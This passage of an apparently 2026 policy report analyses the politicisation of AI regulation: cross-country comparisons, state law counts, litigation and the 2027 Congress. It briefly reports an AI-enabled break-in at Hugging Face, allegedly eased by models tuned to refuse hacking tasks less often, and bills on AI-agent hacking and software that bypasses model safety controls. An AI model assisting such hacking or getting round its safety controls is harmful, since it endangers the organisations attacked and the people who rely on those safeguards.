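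South Korea's parties agreed on AI regulation even while they were bitterly divided over the presidency. The National Assembly passed a framework law on AI by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024. It had impeached the president 12 days earlier over his declaration of martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after the AI vote.

The agreement is less surprising given how mild the Korean law is. Much of it promotes the industry. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending, and take safety measures for the largest models. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and when the law took effect on 22 January 2026 the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. As in Illinois in 2019, supporters of regulation and supporters of industry could therefore vote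 the same way, though an attempt to raise the penalties would test that agreement.

Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but it lapsed in committee when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. His successor's government put more emphasis on investment and adoption. But in September 2026 Canada joined the Finnish-led declaration, which Britain had not signed.

### The cases compared

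The ratings below are rough judgements based on votes, party statements and news coverage, because no survey has measured all five places in the same way.

| Place | Salience | Polarisation | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High by late 2026 | Strong between parties on the role of government, weaker on particular safeguards | President, parties, donors, companies, local residents |
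| European Union | High for companies and governments, lower for voters | Left and right disagree, but the centre agrees on compromises | Commission, member states, party groups, industry |
| Britain | Rose sharply in September 2026 | Weak between parties, with open disagreement inside Labour | Ministers, parliamentary committees, rights groups, artists |
| Australia | Rose after the Medicare breach | Weak between parties | Ministers, economic advisers, AI companies |
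| South Korea | Low when the law passed | Almost none | Officials, legislators, industry |

Institutions probably account for part of the difference. British law limits what parties and outside groups may spend on a national campaign, so nobody could legally run a super PAC the size of Leading the Future there. In the EU, Ursula von der Leyen's Commissions proposed both the AI Act and the omnibus that loosened it, so no party could treat the Act as a rival's achievement to be undone, as Trump treated Biden's executive order.

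Party systems made less difference to how politicians reacted to visible harm. The Grok images led to a ban that members of the European Parliament supported across the political spectrum, much as Congress had passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. The warnings and break-ins of 2026 brought calls for tougher rules in Britain and Australia within weeks of becoming public, even though neither country had a party conflict over AI comparable to that in the United States.

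## What politicisation has done to policymaking

American politicians argued about AI throughout 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models. State legislatures had passed more than a hundred AI laws in the same year. This mixed record bears on three rival claims about what politicisation does to lawmaking:

- **Deadlock:** Once the parties take opposite sides, members who help the other side's bill annoy their own supporters, so bills fail.
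- **Pressure:** Once voters care about an issue, politicians who do nothing risk losing their seats, so bills pass.
- **Symbolism:** Politicians want credit for acting without a fight over costs, so they pass study groups and declarations in place of working rules.

| Claim | Number of laws | Content | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Falls, most of all on disputed subjects | Changes little | Follow party lines |
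| Pressure | Rises soon after alarming events | Stricter duties | Both parties in favour |
| Symbolism | Rises | Few duties, weak enforcement | Large majorities |

Pressure and symbolism both predict more laws, so only the content of the laws can tell them apart.

### Bills and laws since 2023

No single tracker covers all four years, so the table combines several sources. It uses *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy* from MultiState, a firm that follows state bills, and *Policy and Governance* and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. For 2026, it also uses a bill count from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a start-up group, and a New York University count of laws reported by Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

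| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 (MultiState) | 49 (Stanford HAI) |
| 2024 | 634 (MultiState) | 131 (Stanford HAI) or 99 (MultiState) |
| 2025 | 1,208 (MultiState) | 150 (Stanford HAI) or 144 (MultiState) |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 (Engine) | 109 by 1 July (Brennen) |

According to MultiState, 16% of state AI bills became law in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* reports that, on average, fewer than 15% of all state bills become law, so AI bills have fared about as well as others. These figures give little support to the claim that AI legislation is deadlocked in the states.

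State lawmaking on AI slowed a little in 2026. By 1 July 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws, and 39 states had passed at least one, compared with 29 states by the same date in 2026. Brennen thinks federal threats against state laws may have deterred some legislatures, but the pattern is hard to find. Among states where one party held the governorship and both chambers, 61% of the Republican ones and 69% of the Democratic ones had passed an AI law. States that had passed none stood to receive more federal broadband money on average, as expected if the threat to withhold it worked. But that group included California, which had not finished its session, and moving California to the other group reverses the difference.

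Congress looks more deadlocked. Its members introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Stanford HAI counted only 25 federal AI laws passed in the ten years to 2025, although no other G20 country had more.

The political scientist Sarah Binder measures gridlock by listing the most important issues in a given Congress and checking whether it passed a law on each. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) used AI to imitate her method and found that the Congress of 2019 to 2021 passed laws on six of ten such issues. By this standard, the present Congress succeeded on fake intimate images by passing the Take It Down Act, but has failed on frontier safety.

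Politicisation cannot fully explain the failure. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023 either, when the subject was hardly partisan, and observers already blamed a lack of consensus. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties aired their fears at a House roundtable in April 2026, where the Democrat Maxwell Frost said he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails in place". Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold in September that even the weeks after the election would probably be too soon for a broader bill.

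The pressure claim has not yet had a fair test, because most state legislatures had adjourned before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. Their 2027 sessions will be the first full ones since then.

### Why the counts mislead

Counts of new state AI laws in 2025 range from 20 to 159. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 20, considering only bills that could affect private companies' AI. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, counted 73. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, and New York University counted 159. Stanford HAI includes any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

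A broad count of AI laws includes measures with very different purposes. The Institute for Family Studies found that 43 of the 276 state laws it examined were budget measures, some of which paid for AI to help forecast wildfires or control invasive species. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Stanford HAI lists among the prominent state actions of 2025, limits the government's power to restrict AI. A count that includes both this act and California's SB 53 combines laws that push policy in opposite directions.

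Sorting the laws by whom they bind is more informative. MultiState did this for its 144 laws from 2025:

| Main effect | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict particular conduct, mostly making or spreading deepfakes | 67 | 47% |
| Place specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 19% |
| Impose no duties, for example by creating a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Bind only public bodies | 22 | 15% |

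About four in five of these laws impose no specific requirements on AI companies, which supporters of the symbolism claim can cite as evidence. But a law against deepfakes has a practical effect if prosecutors use it, even though it targets the person who makes the image. The number of laws that do bind companies also seems to have grown quickly. The Institute for Family Studies found 33 from 2023 to 2025, and MultiState found 28 in 2025 alone. They used different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the binding laws came in 2025, as one would expect if the pressure claim is right.

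*Regulating AI* (2026) reports that 31 states had asked a committee to examine AI by mid-2026, and that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Setting up a study group is therefore not necessarily a way to avoid acting. The committees may have helped the laws pass, or states that already wanted to regulate may have been quicker to create committees.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a law on outside checks of AI systems will be merely symbolic. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes three such laws from 2026. Virginia told a commission to study whether independent verifiers would be useful. Connecticut started a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois required yearly audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028. A study can lead to a pilot and then to a requirement,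 but a distant start date gives opponents time to weaken the requirement, as happened in Colorado.

### Where the parties still agree

Parinandi and colleagues' study of state roll calls ends in 2022. Bill sponsorship is a rougher guide to what has happened since. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) covers 260 state bills from the first half of 2025, of which Democrats introduced 173, Republicans 84 and members of both parties together only three. Bills that pass have broader support. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of those enacted by July 2026. Counting only main sponsors, the figures were 11% and 7%.

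The parties have nevertheless increasingly legislated on the same subjects. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic states and eight Republican ones passed laws on these or similar products. Republicans were more likely to want strict age checks and parental supervision. Both Democratic and Republican states also restricted health insurers' use of AI and tightened oversight of data centres. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) likewise describes most state bills as attempts to solve concrete problems.

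Agreement is scarce on other subjects. Broad protections against discrimination by AI nearly collapsed in 2026, and only Democratic states have passed safety laws for frontier models. Politicisation seems to have steered state lawmakers away from these two subjects, on which the parties' activists disagree most, and towards children, fraud and electricity bills. Trump's order against state AI laws may have encouraged this, since it exempted child safety and data centres.

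### Lawsuits and investigations in place of laws

A state attorney general can act against an AI company without waiting for new legislation, because ordinary laws on negligence and consumer protection already apply. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Eight states have also brought a suit over the protection of minors.

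Lawsuits can produce rules that legislators could not agree on. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest American cigarette makers, which accepted limits on advertising months after a tobacco bill failed in the Senate. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which would help show what AI companies really believe about the risks.

But a court rules on one defendant and one set of facts. California can argue that OpenAI deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so a break-in was easy to foresee. OpenAI can reply that it was testing the models to discover such dangers. Whichever side wins, other developers may learn little about what precautions they need. Technology companies also fear liability for what their users do. Jones (2026) raises this concern about several state proposals in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial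 Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

More suits are likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general's offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Even the original FRONTIER Act would not have stopped suits under states' general laws.

Congress can also investigate without the president's signature. According to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), a committee chair can usually issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents), and on two of the main House committees the chair need only consult the senior minority member first. Senator Ed Markey has jokingly suggested that Democrats would make heavy use of this power.

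*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the promises so far. Democrats want to question Nvidia about chips that reached China, and 12 contractors about surveillance for the Department of Homeland Security. A group of 37 House Democrats asked federal agencies to investigate Google over a plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for their students. At least one Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, has also asked for answers about Nvidia's chief executive.

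Committees could also demand the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models. The administration may refuse, and a chair would have to go to court to make it comply. Investigations can expose a problem and embarrass a company, but they don't impose a lasting duty on anyone.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

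Members have many proposals ready besides the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The table lists some that Crowell & Moring describe.

| Proposal | Backers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bars release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (D) | Prohibits models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties |
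| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | Has NIST lead the testing of models and bans software for bypassing their safety controls |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Lets victims sue over hacking by AI agents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D) | Has NIST write security standards for organisations that use agents |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Mike Rounds (R), with Warner | Creates a commission on how to help workers as AI changes jobs |

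Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat better known for attacking technology monopolies, now cites the industry's own warnings of human extinction and plans a "national federal charter" for AI companies, similar to a bank's, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. The government could withdraw the charter if a company broke the rules. The charter would also resemble the licensing that Republicans say they most dislike.

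Democrats have not decided which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee with the House, but he lost the leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A single committee could build expertise and keep a bill from being split up, as the Great American AI Act was. But select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor, and the chairs of existing committees, which have that power, would resent losing the subject. A dispute over jurisdiction could take up months of a two-year Congress.

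Critics on the left also distrust the people already in charge of AI policy. The five members of the House Democrats' AI commission have all received unusually large support from AI investors, executives or super PACs, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, is likely to chair the House science committee. The investor Ron Conway and his wife gave $44,000 to her fundraising committee and $14,000 to her campaign. But the commission also includes Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, so such support does not settle how a member will behave.

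Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, but he has not threatened to veto every AI bill, and he signed the Take It Down Act. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to fit their proposals to the White House's March outline, but acknowledged that this would be difficult because constituents want more than it offers. Legislators could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to reject. Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025 and failed, even with the president's support.

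### What happened to the experts

Expert advice has changed most clearly in who testifies to Congress. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between the 2023–24 Congress and 2025, the first year of the current Congress, academics' share of witnesses fell from 25% to 15%, industry's rose from 27% to 37%, and government's fell from 15% to 10%. About 15 academics still testified in 2025, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017.

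Companies now build most frontier models, which gives members of Congress a good reason to invite them to testify. But the majority party chooses most witnesses, and Republicans gained control of both chambers in 2025. If academics' share of witnesses recovers under Democratic chairs in 2027, party control will look like the better explanation for the decline.

Federal officials have had the least freedom to choose their words, as Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" showed. Collin Burns was removed as director of the testing centre partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which gives other specialists a reason to hesitate to take a government job.

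Companies have changed their positions more than once. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, and in September 2026 Altman agreed that development should slow. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, complained that OpenAI's lobbyists now claimed "to have supported all the bills they lobbied against". Political calculation could explain the latest change, but so could the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

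There is little sign of a change among prominent researchers. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter, was still comparing the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette in December 2026. But famous professors have less to lose than their junior colleagues. The administration has cancelled science grants connected with diversity and climate, and political appointees now take part in award decisions, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A young researcher who studies bias in AI therefore has reason to describe the project as "reliability" or "security". Comparing the wording of grant applications before and after January 2025, with privately funded researchers as a control group, could show how common this is.

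### Party allies or neutrality

Campaigners for AI safety disagree about whether to work mainly through the Democrats. The best argument for doing so is that parties control what legislatures vote on. A sympathetic committee chair can give a bill a hearing, a sympathetic Speaker can bring it to the floor, and a party that has promised its voters action suffers politically if it does nothing. Neutral groups lack this leverage and may end up supporting whatever nobody objects to. The record in the states supports this argument. Legislatures under Democratic control passed all the frontier safety laws, and Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

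The best argument for neutrality is that AI rules have to last. Democrats passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025, in the same tax bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. A safety regime that stops every time the White House changes party would do little against a risk that grows every year. Neutrality also protects the experts' main asset, that both sides may believe them. If voters come to regard concern about AI as a Democratic opinion, some Republicans will reject it for that reason alone.

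In December 2026 a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to build public pressure outside the parties for a halt to all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Supporters and critics can both cite that precedent, because the freeze had enough popular support for the House to endorse it in 1983 but never became law. The Democratic presidential candidate Walter Mondale adopted it the next year and lost 49 states, though mostly for other reasons.

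The right choice probably depends on where a campaign needs votes. In a state that Democrats control, party allies can pass a law within one session. Until 2029, a bill in Congress needs Republican senators and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto, so a group that only Democrats trust will struggle. Researchers who advise both parties have the most to lose by choosing a side, because they cannot easily become neutral again.

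Some members of Congress are trying to maintain a neutral forum on AI. In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of the month. When an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to consult its contacts in industry, government and intelligence and advise Congress on how to respond. Lofgren expects politicisation to make AI bills trickier than those on quantum computing or fusion, but she still counts AI among the subjects on which her committee has usually found bipartisan support.
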